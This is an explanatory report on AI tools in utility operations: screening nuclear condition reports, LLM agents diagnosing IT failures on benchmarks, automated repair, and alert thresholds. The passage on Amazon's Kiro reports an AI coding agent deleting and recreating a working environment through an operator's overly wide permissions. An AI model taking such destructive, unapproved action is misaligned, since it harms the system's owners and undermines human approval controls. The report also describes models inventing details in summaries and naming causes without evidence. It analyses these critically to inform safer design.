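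| Link to past cases | Find reports with the same words | Finds reports with similar wording | Can explain a link, but may invent one |
| Find trends | Count chosen terms | Counts the codes it assigns | Can name groups of related reports |
| Draft a summary | Fill in a template | Cannot write one | Writes fluently, but may add details |

The first step is to collect only the information the screeners had when they assessed each report. A plant's archive also holds fields that staff filled in weeks later, such as the results of an investigation. If engineers train a classifier on the whole record, it will learn that reports with long investigations are serious. It will score well on old reports but fail on new ones, which have no investigation yet. EPRI calls this "forward leak" and lists it among the common causes of failure.

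Cleaning the text can introduce errors. One utility in EPRI's survey corrected spelling using Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of single-character changes needed to turn one piece of text into another. The measure is useful for misspelt words but risky for equipment numbers, because "pump 2A" and "pump 2B" differ by only one character.

Linking similar reports is safer than deleting apparent duplicates. Two workers may report the same leak on the same morning, and the plant needs only one repair. But a third report three weeks later, in nearly the same words, may mean that the repair failed.

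Keyword rules for classifying severity are easy to read, but EPRI says that even simple trained classifiers almost always do better. It gives the example of a rule that treats any mention of high-pressure safety injection, an emergency cooling system, as a sign of a nuclear safety problem. The rule would also flag a report that an operator arrived late for training on that system. Engineers can add exceptions, but each exception needs further exceptions. In EPRI's own survey, however, the best model at one plant, which EPRI calls Utility E, applied rules first and then a trained model. Its accuracy was about 79%, which was too low for the plant to automate anything.

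The simplest classifiers count words and ignore their order, so they cannot distinguish "pump A failed after valve B was repaired" from "valve B failed after pump A was repaired". Newer models can, because they represent each word by numbers that depend on the words around it. Large language models extend this approach. *A Knowledge-Informed Large Language Model Framework for U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (2024) applies one to a related task, finding past events that challenged control and safety systems while a reactor was shut down. Analysts use these events to calculate the plant's risk, and otherwise have to search large numbers of old reports for them by hand.

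Errors matter less when a model routes reports to departments. A model at EPRI's Utility G chooses among about 325 groups, and departments are already used to passing on reports that reach them by mistake.

To find trends, staff give each report one or more codes from a standard list and count how often each code appears. A classifier can apply the codes to years of old reports that would be too expensive to recode by hand. Topic modelling needs no codes. The software finds sets of words that tend to occur in the same reports, and an engineer decides what each set means. With either method, a count may rise for harmless reasons. During a refuelling shutdown, for example, many more people are inspecting valves, so reports about valves will probably increase even if the valves are no worse. In a set of slides, Alvey of Exelon proposes using such trends to inform regulatory inspections, where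 misreading a count could lead inspectors to look in the wrong place.

### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incident reports are serious. A model that marks every report as not serious will be 99% accurate but miss all 100 serious ones.

Real plants have similar proportions. Exelon, which then ran the largest US fleet of nuclear plants, presented its figures for 2017 to 2021 at a workshop of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. Of about 409,000 condition reports, 4,210 had one of the three severity levels that count as significant, and only five had level 1. A program that assigned level 4 to every report, without using the text, would have matched the recorded level 98.6% of the time.

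Two models with the same accuracy can also differ completely in value. The figures below are invented, again with 100 serious reports among 10,000.

| Model | Serious reports found | Ordinary reports wrongly marked serious | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| B | 90 | 300 | 96.9% |
| C | 0 | 210 | 96.9% |

Model B is the only useful one, but its accuracy is the same as C's and lower than A's because the 9,900 ordinary reports dominate the calculation. A plant therefore needs to know the recall for each severity level and the number of reports used to calculate it. Even Exelon, with five level 1 reports in about five years, had too few to measure recall at that level.

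EPRI says that the industry has misread accuracy figures several times. People became excited about a pilot with 90% accuracy, then discovered that a single outcome made up 88% of the data, so always predicting that outcome would have been right 88% of the time.

### Published deployments

EPRI surveyed unnamed utilities that were building or using automated screening in 2022. Most of the figures come from the utilities themselves. The contractor Nuclearn wrote the guide, which advises utilities to consider hiring an experienced contractor or vendor, so its generally enthusiastic tone warrants some caution.

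Utility D, the plant that spent $112 a report, used IBM's Watson software. Staff spent two months marking the words and phrases in 750 old reports that indicated each label. The model then suggested a priority (whether the condition was adverse to quality), a severity level and an owner.

| Field | Accuracy in the pilot | Accuracy after more training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Priority | 82.8% | 96.9% |
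| Severity | 75.9% | 83.1% |
| Both correct | 62.1% | 80.0% |

One report in five therefore still had at least one of these two fields wrong. EPRI does not give accuracy for each class, so these figures do not show how well the model detects serious reports. The severity result is also less impressive than it looks, because EPRI says that severity labels usually split about 80/19/1. At a plant with that split, a model that always chose the most common level would score about 80%.

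In August 2020 the screening committee at Utility D began reviewing the model's output by exception, and the plant dropped its pre-screening and the committee's meeting. EPRI puts the new cost at about $13 a report. But the software alone costs $125,000 a year, or nearly $14 a report for 9,000 reports, so EPRI's figure appears to leave out the time of the people who still check the output.

Utility G, which receives about 20,000 reports a year and built its own models, moved more slowly. From autumn 2019 to summer 2021, the severity model only made recommendations, and the committee still screened every report. The utility then let reports on which the model is highly confident bypass the committee and go straight to management review. These make up about 20% of reports, or some 4,000 a year. People still screen the other 80%.

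Utility G claims 100% accuracy on severity for the automated reports. This is plausible if most of them concern trivial matters, but the claim's reliability depends on how well the classifications were checked. EPRI found no specific quality-control method in any of the deployments, and none of the utilities monitored its system as it would other core software. If a serious report is classified as minor and never rechecked, it will be counted as correct.

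A second model at Utility G has a safer design. Engineers there review equipment failures to decide whether an item lost a function covered by the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to track how well important equipment performs. The model can return only "no" or "indeterminate", so it cannot report a lost function by mistake, though a wrong "no" can still hide one. Engineers decide the indeterminate cases. Utility G estimated that the model could settle about 40% of the reviews with almost no errors.

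Trend coding was the only task that Utility G had fully automated, which it did in mid-2019. EPRI recommends automating trend coding first, because a wrong code does little harm, and severity classification later. It also expects plants to keep people handling the most critical reports, and suggests simple rules that send reports about safety culture or from auditors to people too. A keyword rule works well for this, since a false match takes only a few minutes of someone's time.

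Exelon's results would be valuable because its archive is large. Exelon appears to be EPRI's Utility A, which trained its models on roughly 600,000 reports from several plants and planned to pilot automated screening in early 2022. Its goal was to reduce screening effort by about 80% at first and 95% later. Xcel Nuclear has also developed screening models, but NEI describes their purpose without giving results.

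The more fields a model fills in, the more likely a report is to contain an error. EPRI calculates that if a model gets each field right 95% of the time, it will get every field right on about 86% of reports with three fields and about 60% of reports with ten. The patent *Automated screening, remediation, and disposition of issues in energy facilities* describes a design in which several models assess different aspects of a report and give a separate confidence value for each. A reviewer could then concentrate on the fields with low confidence values.

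### The MIRACLE project

Idaho National Laboratory has worked on the same problem for several years. Its MIRACLE software ("Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries") began with topic modelling and trained models. EPRI reports that a pilot with data from several sites identified common themes, and that models trained across sites performed better than those for a single utility.

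The software screens reports by giving a confidence score on whether each one describes a condition adverse to quality. In *MIRACLE*, the laboratory's licensing page, Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues claim that it performs 5% better than other products, but they do not name the measure, such as accuracy or recall, or give the number of reports. In Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry*, Ahmad Al Rashdan says that the machine outperformed people every time, also without giving figures. This claim is hard to assess without knowing who decided the right answers. If the right answers were human screeners' past decisions, a model could match those decisions but could hardly beat them.

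The laboratory does not propose to remove people, and Reuters Events reports that a human will oversee such systems for the foreseeable future and that the systems will not perform safety-related functions. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) has also divided the wider process of managing maintenance work, from screening and planning to scheduling and execution, into separate decisions to identify those that software could take over.

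### ARIIA: requests for field visits

Enedis, the company behind CartoLine, applies trained language models to a much larger volume of text in its ARIIA system, which processes requests for field visits rather than incident reports. Electricity suppliers send about 2.5 million of these requests a year, and some visits fail because the request was badly described. For example, a supplier might ask for one kind of job while the comment describes a customer who needs another.

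E.DSO's *ARIIA* (2025) describes three French-language models, each for a different type of visit, that predict whether the supplier's comment fits the job requested. Enedis trained each model on 7,000 cases that its own experts had labelled for this purpose, so the labels match the model's task exactly. Nuclear plants, by contrast, usually train their models on past committee decisions.

Every morning, planners receive a list of visits that are likely to fail. They can call the customer, change the type of visit or cancel it. In the fuller account of E.DSO's *ARIIA*, planners make these decisions, though a shorter web version could be read to mean that the software itself reclassifies or cancels requests.

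Enedis says that the system avoided 65,000 failed or unnecessary visits in 2023 and saved €3.7 million, or about €57 a visit. Those visits equal 2.6% of 2.5 million requests. The count must depend partly on judgement, because nobody can observe whether a cancelled visit would have failed. E.DSO does not report the system's precision or recall, or explain how Enedis counted the visits. Enedis could test the figure by letting a random sample of flagged visits go ahead and recording how many failed.

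Mistakes here usually do little harm. A missed case leads to a wasted trip, and a false alert leads to a phone call, unless the planner cancels a visit that the customer needed. A nuclear plant cannot use ARIIA's results as evidence for safety screening, where a single missed report may matter more than thousands of saved hours, but it could also create labels specifically for the task.

### Errors peculiar to text

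Past labels are often inconsistent. NEI notes that the outcome of a review can depend on the reviewer's experience and familiarity with the issue. EPRI estimates, from experience rather than a formal study, that people get 1% to 2% of highly important fields and 25% or more of trend codes wrong. If a quarter of the codes in a test set are wrong, a model that always gives the right code will score only 75%, while one that reproduces the screeners' habits may score higher. Before training a model, a plant can have two people label the same few hundred reports independently. Where they often disagree, clarifying the label's definition will help more than improving the algorithm.

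Incident reports often omit context because the writer expects colleagues to know it. A note that a backup pump was slow to start sounds minor, but the problem is serious if the main pump is out of service that day. That fact is in the maintenance schedule, and neither a classifier nor a language model can use it unless someone supplies the schedule. How much effort a plant devotes to a problem can also depend on things outside the report. EPRI gives the example of managers who order a deeper investigation because they want a recurring problem to stop.

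Invented details are a particular risk in generated summaries. EPRI explains language models using a sentence about an oil leak found on an auxiliary feedwater component, with one word hidden. Someone who knows nuclear plants would guess "pump", "seal" or "bearing", and a model learns to make similar guesses. This helps with classification but is dangerous in a summary. If a technician wrote only that there was oil on the floor beside a pump, a model may write that the pump's seal leaked. This is plausible enough that a hurried reader will accept it, and maintenance staff may order a seal before anyone has inspected the pump.

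A model can also wrongly attribute an event to the cause of earlier ones. NERC gives the example of a generator that has repeatedly had to limit its output because of its fuel supply. If a later limit has a different cause, a model that relies on the earlier reports may still attribute it to fuel. Giving a language model similar past cases usually helps it but makes this error more likely. Once the false cause is in the archive, it can lead to further errors of the same kind. EPRI warns of a similar loop in classifiers and tells plants to exclude automated labels from later training data.

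A summary is easier to check if the software must attach the sentence from the original note that supports each fact, and write "cause not stated" when the note gives no cause. Past cases can appear in a separate list so that readers do not mistake the cause of an earlier incident for a finding about the current one. The summary should link to the full note.

### Sampling the low-priority reports

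Staff quickly notice when software marks a trivial report as serious, because someone has to deal with it. A serious report marked as minor may go unnoticed, since nobody has a reason to reopen it. Staff can find these errors by putting a random sample of low-priority reports through the ordinary human process.

EPRI recommends a blind sample, in which the screeners do not know that a report is part of a quality check. They must also not see the software's label, or they may just agree with it. For the long run, EPRI suggests sampling 5% to 10% of the reports that would otherwise bypass human review, and more when a system is new or has just changed.

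Suppose that software marks 9,000 reports as low priority in a year and that 20 of them are serious. A 5% sample contains 450 reports and will include one of the 20 on average. Finding even one serious report in the sample is therefore a strong warning, because there may be about 20 in the whole group. Finding none is only weak reassurance, because the sample would miss all 20 more than a third of the time.

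Screeners need to work from the original note. If they see only a generated summary, an invented seal leak or a copied fuel problem will look like part of the record. They also need the equipment's history and the maintenance schedule for that day, or they will lack the same context as the software. When a screener and the software disagree, a second person should decide without knowing which label is the software's, because the screener may be wrong.

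## Monitoring corporate information systems

A company's computers produce records continuously, while written reports arrive only as fast as staff can write them. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 90 software failures from public datasets, each with between 37,000 and 5.6 million rows of telemetry.

Many large business applications now consist of small programs, known as services, that call one another over a network. A payment page may call one service to look up the customer, another to fetch the balance and a third to contact the bank. When one service fails, those that depend on it return errors, while the failed service may record nothing. Much of monitoring is finding the one fault that caused many alerts. Most of the evidence below comes from cloud companies and test systems, not utilities.

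### From telemetry to a trouble ticket

A hypothetical utility keeps its customer records in one database. Forty services use it, including billing, payments, the public outage map and the call-centre screens, and the company runs three identical copies of each service. At 14:03 the database runs out of disk space and stops accepting connections.

A small program on each machine sends four kinds of record to a central store. Metrics are numbers taken at regular intervals, such as memory use, requests per minute and the share of requests that fail. Logs are lines of text that software writes as it runs. Traces follow one request from service to service and record how long each call took, so they show which service depends on which. Events record changes such as restarts. The machines' clocks must be synchronized. If the database's clock runs two minutes fast, its failure can appear to begin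 after the errors it caused.

Software then scores the telemetry for anomalies. For metrics, it often uses the z-score, which ERCOT also applies to electricity prices. Suppose that 0.2% of payment requests normally fail, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and that the database normally handles 12,000 requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 1,000. At 14:04, 35% of payment requests fail, a z-score of 348, and the database handles no requests, a z-score of −12. The payment service has by far the larger score even though nothing is wrong with it, and a detector that flags only rises will miss the drop in database requests.

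The software first strips out the parts of each log line that vary, such as account numbers and times, which reduces thousands of different lines to a few hundred templates. It then counts how often each template appears. If the template for a refused database connection normally appears twice an hour, a sudden jump to hundreds a minute is easy to detect even if nobody wrote a rule for it.

If each copy of each service raises one alert for errors and another for slow responses, staff receive 40 × 3 × 2 = 240 alerts within a few minutes. The database adds one more if someone has set an alert for missing requests.

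Grouping software combines alerts that start at about the same time on services that call one another. If its map of the calls is accurate, it combines the 241 alerts into one incident with the database at the bottom, but an outdated map may lead it to create six incidents, and six teams will start work. Grouping can also hide an unrelated fault. If another server fails at 14:06, its alerts may disappear into the large group, and nobody will look at them until the database is working again.

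The trouble ticket then has to go to a team, and choosing the team requires a guess about the cause. Software that picks the service with the most alerts, or the highest score, would send this ticket to the payments team, who would find their service working as designed. A better rule is to trace the failing calls to the last service in the chain and send the ticket to the team responsible for it. A classifier trained on old tickets can also route tickets well, but it will repeat past misrouting, as the models that route nuclear condition reports do.

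Root-cause analysis begins once the right people have the ticket. The database team finds the full disk. A warning that it was 90% full had arrived at 11:30, too early for the software to include it in the group. The disk filled because a new version of the billing software, installed that morning, wrote a line to it for every request. The root cause could be the database, the disk or the new version, depending on how far back the team traces the failure, and each would need a different repair. Restarting the database will fail while the disk is full. Clearing space will bring the services back, but the disk will fill again unless the company also removes the faulty version.

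Bi and colleagues describe a comparable failure in a demonstration web shop. The shopping-cart service could no longer reach the inventory service, whose requests fell from about 1,450 a minute to none. The inventory service raised no errors, while the cart's error rate rose from 1.7% to 32.5%. Two statistical methods that score only increases in a metric ranked the inventory service's request count second to last among 373 metrics. An agent (a language model inside a program that lets it run queries and read the results) was told to follow the chain of calls from the first alert. It stopped at the cart because no calls were reaching the inventory service. Agents that were free to search the logs found the refused connections and identified the right service.

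### How well language models diagnose failures

Engineers at cloud companies have long relied on written troubleshooting guides. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from Microsoft, whose engineers had linked more than 4,000 guides to thousands of incidents. Incidents of the second severity level took about 13 hours on average to bring under control with the right guide attached, compared with about 18 without. Familiar problems are more likely to have a guide, so the guides may not account for the whole difference.

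Microsoft also tried GPT models on its incidents. According to *Beyond Microservices* (2026), the study showed that the models could propose plausible causes and repairs directly from incident data. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) has since made a public test of similar tasks, using incident reports from five cloud-based systems. But a written report already contains some of an engineer's thinking, whereas a monitoring tool has to start from telemetry.

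Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) set that harder task, using 335 failures from three enterprise systems and more than 68 GB of logs, metrics and traces. For each failure, the model has to identify one or more of the time, the component and the reason. In January 2025 the best entry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an agent Microsoft had designed for the task, was fully correct on 38 failures (11.34%). The agent was partly responsible for the low score. In runs examined for *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), it often skipped some available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

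Results have since improved a great deal. Huang and colleagues tested newer models on the most recent fifth of the OpenRCA failures. With GPT-5.5, Microsoft's agent reached 31.8%, and Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, reached 44.9% with no special preparation for diagnosis. Their own OpsHarness, which adds lessons from earlier failures on the same system, averaged 58.0% across the three systems. However, the test sets are small. Scores on the telecommunications system move in steps of about nine points, which implies only 11 failures.

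OpsHarness drafts lessons from both correct and incorrect diagnoses, and keeps a lesson only if it doesn't worsen diagnoses on a separate set of cases. By the end of a long run of cases, the full system was right 83% of the time, compared with 43% for a version that learned nothing and 33% for a version that kept its lessons without this check. One bad lesson was to give more weight to network anomalies. It helped with the failures that had prompted it, but caused the model to misdiagnose processor and memory faults that it had previously diagnosed correctly. A company that lets a tool learn from its own past diagnoses needs to test each lesson as it would test new software.

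Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) tests agents on snapshots of failed systems that run on Kubernetes, software that starts copies of services and places them on machines. The agent has to list the faulty components and nothing else. It scores zero if it misses any cause, and 0.5 if it finds the only cause but also names one component that was not at fault. The best model scored 47% at the launch in May 2026. On the later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2%. Longer investigations did not lead to higher scores. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46%. Agents that kept searching tended to list symptoms as causes.

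*Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) replays recorded failures through ordinary diagnostic tools. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran nine agent designs on a sample from a set of failures that its developers had built to be difficult. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation Aware Benchmark* reports that the set's developers injected 9,152 faults to obtain 1,430 validated failures, because older tests were too simple and may have made diagnosis methods look better than they are.

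| Test | Failures | Data available to the model | What counted as correct | Best score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenRCA, Microsoft, January 2025 | 335 | Logs, metrics, traces | Every element asked for (time, component, reason) | 11.3% |
| OpenRCA, Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Latest fifth of the 335 | The same, plus lessons from earlier failures | The complete root cause, ranked first | 58.0% |
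| ITBench-AA, Artificial Analysis and IBM | 59 | Alerts, events, logs, metrics, traces, system map | All causes named, with a penalty for extra ones | 56.2% |
| *Cloud-OpsBench* | 754 | Recorded system states, through diagnostic tools | Joint accuracy of the diagnosis | 78% and 68% on two systems |
| RCABench, Lu and colleagues | 500 | Logs, metrics, traces | A faulty service named first | 90.0% |
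| RCAtlas, Bi and colleagues | 90 | Telemetry, the incident period, a list of candidates | A faulty component named first | 88.9% |

The scores near 90% come from the tests that require only the name of the faulty component. In the invented example, "the database" would be fully correct on those tests, even if the model had not identified that the disk was full. OpenRCA may also require the time and the reason, and ITBench-AA deducts marks for anything wrongly named as a cause.

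Bi and colleagues also made their test easier than real diagnosis. They told the model when the incident happened, and they excluded failures that had left no detectable evidence in the telemetry, which was one of the most common reasons for rejecting a case. Their 88.9% is best read as accuracy on failures that can be diagnosed from the available data. It is still much better than older methods. The best purely statistical method, a z-score ranking, found the right component 38.9% of the time, and random guessing did so 5.5% of the time.

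Speed and cost are no longer serious obstacles. The most accurate run took 277 seconds and cost about 26 cents per failure, and another setup answered in 45 seconds with 85.6% accuracy. Consistency is a bigger concern with cheaper models. Codex with GPT-6 Luna, a mid-priced model, scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs on the same 90 failures. A utility that tests such tools only once on each past incident could easily pick the wrong one.

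A high average may not hold for a particular company either. *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) examines results for 11 separate systems and warns engineers not to treat the overall winner as a recommendation for their own system. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence from production, using 88 confirmed anomalies at an unnamed cloud provider. General agents ranked the right cause first 24% of the time on their own and 74% of the time with OpsHarness. If the team again held back a fifth of the cases for testing, those percentages are based on about 18 anomalies. The 24% figure is the more useful warning for a company that plans to connect a general agent to its telemetry and do nothing else.

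### Why a plausible diagnosis can be wrong

A failure spreads along the calls between services, so many components look abnormal at once and several explanations fit the same data. People, too, can mistake an affected component for the cause. At the cloud provider that Huang and colleagues studied, an engineer saw a database's active sessions fall from 391 to 52 and concluded that the database was at fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that repairing it had not helped. The actual cause was a container, an isolated package of running software, whose processor use had risen from 1.6% to 98%. This is the reverse of the invented example, in which the database caused the failure but showed little sign of it.

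Models can also name the correct cause without collecting the evidence needed to confirm it, as GPT-5 did in *Cloud-OpsBench* in 33.1% of cases on one system and 29.4% on the other. Lu and colleagues cite a similar gap in OpenRCA 2.0, the successor to Microsoft's test, where agents named a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path to it only 61.5% of the time. An engineer reading the answer during an outage cannot tell a lucky guess from a sound diagnosis unless the answer includes the evidence.

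Lu and colleagues examined all 154 failed runs of one agent design, 50 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 104 with Qwen 3.5, to find out where the reasoning goes wrong. The percentages below are shares of those runs, and one run can contain several errors. The last column gives a check that staff could make.

| Error | Sonnet | Qwen | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread which side of a call a record described | 86% | 62% | Confirm which service made the call and which failed to answer |
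| Never tested the claimed link between two services | 54% | 68% | Open a trace that crosses the link |
| Took the loudest signal for the cause | 42% | 33% | List what the suspect itself depends on |
| Took silence for health | 30% | 44% | Look for a fall in requests as well as a rise in errors |
| Never compared with a healthy period | 26% | 52% | Plot the same metric for the hour before |
| Never checked that the cause came first | 4% | 9% | Compare start times |

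Because the team coded only failed runs, the table does not show how often successful runs contained the same errors. A second experiment gives better evidence that the errors matter. The team added software that prompts an agent to gather the missing evidence and verify its conclusion. On two other sets of failures, accuracy rose by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points across all configurations.

Suppose a model processes the 241 alerts and outputs the diagnosis that the payment service is overloaded. This is plausible because the payment service has the highest score and responds slowly, but an engineer can test it in a few minutes. Payment requests have not increased since 14:00, so overload is unlikely. A trace of one failed payment ends at the database. Billing has the same errors, and the few services that don't use the database are healthy. None of these checks alone proves that the database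 is at fault, but together they make overload very unlikely.

A well-designed tool would make these checks quicker. *JustDiag!* (2026) proposes that a diagnosis include its supporting evidence, the alternatives considered, any remaining contradictions, and whether the search ended with the case solved or still uncertain. The last item is rare and valuable, because without it a model that ran out of time can write as confidently as one that found the fault.

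### From diagnosis to repair

A wrong diagnosis wastes an engineer's time, but software that acts on it automatically can cause a second failure. AIOpsLab's *Leaderboard*, from a Microsoft project, scores AI agents separately on detecting, locating, diagnosing and repairing failures. The leading agent, which uses the old GPT-4 model, detected every failure, located 60%, diagnosed 83% and repaired 67%. The runner-up repaired 55%. Several of the percentages match fractions such as 6 of 11 and 6 of 13, so each stage probably had only about a dozen tasks. Newer models would probably do better. The scores also don't show whether a failed repair left the system as it was or made it worse, which a company needs to know.

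Restarting a service is the mildest common repair, but it erases whatever the service held in memory, including evidence of what went wrong. If an agent restarts all 120 copies in the example at once, they will reconnect to the database at the same time and may overload it just as it recovers. Changing a setting, such as the number of connections a database accepts, is easy to reverse if the agent recorded the old value. Rolling software back to the previous version is often the best response to a faulty release, but if the new version has already changed how the database stores its records, the old one may be unable to read them. Deleting data or whole systems may be impossible to undo.

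The dispute over Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, concerns a deletion of this kind. The Financial Times reported a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in mid-December 2025. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper relied on four unnamed people, and Amazon has not published its internal report. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, a repost of press coverage, adds that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. It also says that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to make a change, but had its operator's permissions, which were wider than expected.

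Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It called the interruption brief, without giving a duration, and said it affected only Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. The newspaper and Amazon also disagree about an earlier incident. According to Gizmodo, the newspaper claimed that this incident involved Kiro but affected no customer-facing service. Amazon says the claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

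Both accounts trace the damage to permissions, regardless of Amazon's distinction between user error and AI error. The operator's wide access let the agent delete a working environment. A person with the same access could also have deleted it, but many engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a problem in it, and the permissions did not prevent the agent from proceeding. According to Amazon, the damage was small because the affected system served one region and one product. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

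A repair agent therefore needs its own account, never a copy of an engineer's, with a short list of permitted actions on named systems. For example, it might restart one copy of the billing service at a time, wait for the error rate to fall, and stop if it rises. The list would not include deletion, and staff would approve any rollback.

The limits also have to be enforced outside the language model, since an instruction in its prompt is only more text for it to interpret. *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from the International Society of Automation, describes how engineers solved a similar problem in very high-consequence control systems, where the software was too large to verify completely. They wrapped the complex device in a simple, logic-based one that they could test in full. A small, fixed program would limit a repair agent in the same way by checking every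 command before it reaches a server.

### Separating business systems from control systems

At a utility, the most important limit is the boundary between the business network and the network that controls equipment. Installing updates or restarting machines at short notice is routine in an office but dangerous in a control room. Restarting a SCADA server by mistake can leave operators without measurements or the means to open a breaker, while the same mistake with a billing server delays some bills. Control equipment also stays in service for decades, and some older devices stop responding when ordinary office software scans them.

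Security is the other reason for the separation. Business computers receive e-mail and connect to the internet, so intruders usually start there. In 2015, attackers entered the office networks of Ukrainian distribution companies through infected e-mail attachments, obtained logins that gave them access to the control systems, and cut off customers' power by opening breakers remotely.

Utilities therefore place firewalls between the two networks, and usually a buffer zone where servers hold copies of data for the other side. Some use one-way gateways, whose hardware can only send data out of the control network. Grid measurements, equipment condition and outage records travel outward to planners, maintenance staff and the public outage map. Maintenance and market schedules, demand forecasts and software updates travel inward, as do remote logins for engineers and equipment suppliers. These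 logins are among the riskiest connections because they can carry commands.

Failures can still affect both sides despite the separation. If the database in the example fails during a storm, every breaker still works, but the software that matches customers' calls to transformers may lose the records it needs, so operators would know less about where the power is out. The two networks may also share telecommunications links, login servers or backup systems. A monitoring tool installed on both sides is another shared component and can itself cause an outage.

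A diagnostic model can safely work on copies of control-system telemetry in the buffer zone. These copies are enough to identify a failed telecommunications link as the reason for missing readings from twenty substations, so the model does not need a login on the control network. A repair agent that restarts business servers should not have a login there.

There is little public evidence of how utilities use such tools on their own information systems. Southern California Edison's Orca chatbot comes close, but it only answers engineers' questions, and its published description gives no measured rate of correct diagnoses. According to the International Society of Automation's briefing, many utilities are exploring chatbots and virtual assistants for customer service, internal engineering support and workflow improvements. This indicates interest on the business side, but not results in detecting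 or repairing failures. None of the diagnosis tests described above used a utility's systems, so a utility would have to measure accuracy on its own past incidents.

The briefing's "bright line" is that generative AI must not act autonomously in high-consequence control systems, though it may advise a person, the "command broker", who makes the final decision. A group of equipment suppliers helped to develop this position, which is not official policy of the society. Their main argument is that a generative model can respond differently to the same input. Bi and colleagues, for example, obtained three scores ranging from 62% to 76% from one unchanged setup.

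The briefing expresses less concern about conventional machine learning because it can be deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output. But this is limited assurance, because a deterministic detector also repeats its mistakes. For example, the z-score detector that ignores falling request counts will miss the failed database every time.

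## Setting alert thresholds

Grid detectors, report classifiers and monitoring tools for computer systems all produce scores, and a company has to decide how high a score must be before someone investigates. A low threshold catches more incidents but raises more false alerts. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers of safety systems usually set the threshold very low to avoid missing critical events. They can easily underestimate how many false alerts this will cause, because the number depends mainly on how many healthy cases the tool checks.

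### From base rate to precision

Suppose a distribution company checks 10,000 circuits every day and 5 of them have a developing fault. Its detection tool has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 faulty circuits and about 100 of the 9,995 healthy ones. Staff receive about 104 alerts a day, and precision is about 4%.

Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has seen evidence of it, expresses this calculation in general form. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. A circuit picked at random is faulty and flagged with probability b × r, and healthy and flagged with probability (1 − b) × f. Precision is the first as a share of the two together:

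precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is 0.0005, so precision is 0.00045 / (0.00045 + 0.009995), or 4.3%.

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 4.8%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 8.3%. Reaching 50% precision at the same recall would require cutting false alerts to 4.5 a day. The false-positive rate would then be about 0.045%, roughly 22 times lower than the tool's.

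Computer security has the same problem in a more extreme form. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson assumed a small network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them from two intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 98% would be false.

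Raising the threshold cuts false alerts, but it also lowers recall. The figures below are invented, except that the first row repeats the example.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 90% | 1% | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Medium | 80% | 0.3% | 4 | 30 | 12% |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 3 | 10 | 23% |
| Very high | 40% | 0.02% | 2 | 2 | 50% |

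A high precision, such as CartoLine's field confirmation rate of more than 95%, may therefore come at the price of many missed faults.

### When a visit is worth its cost

The best threshold depends on what each kind of error costs. A visit costs the same whether or not the crew finds a fault. Without a visit, the company risks a loss that the crew could have prevented. It should therefore inspect when

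probability of failure × avoidable loss > cost of a visit

The threshold is the cost of a visit divided by the avoidable loss. If a visit costs €400 and a failure costs €20,000, the company should inspect any circuit with a probability of failure above 400 / 20,000, or 2%.

By this rule, 4% precision can be good enough. If every developing fault would otherwise cause a failure, visiting all 104 circuits costs about €42,000 a day and avoids losses of €90,000. But many of those visits are not worth making. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one adds about 70 visits a day, which cost €28,000 and avoid only €10,000 in losses, because they find an average of one fault every two days. Only about 0.7% of those extra alerts are real, so the company should stay at the medium threshold. Moving from high to medium is worthwhile, since nearly 5% of the extra alerts are real.

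The avoidable loss also varies. If crews can find and repair only half of the faults in time, the average avoidable loss is €10,000 and the threshold rises to 4%. The threshold might be 0.2% for a circuit that supplies a hospital and 20% for one that supplies a few holiday homes.

### Checking the probabilities

The cost rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of the circuits scored at 2%, for example, about 2 in 100 must fail if nobody intervenes. Many tools do not produce calibrated scores. An autoencoder's score has no upper limit, so it is not a probability.

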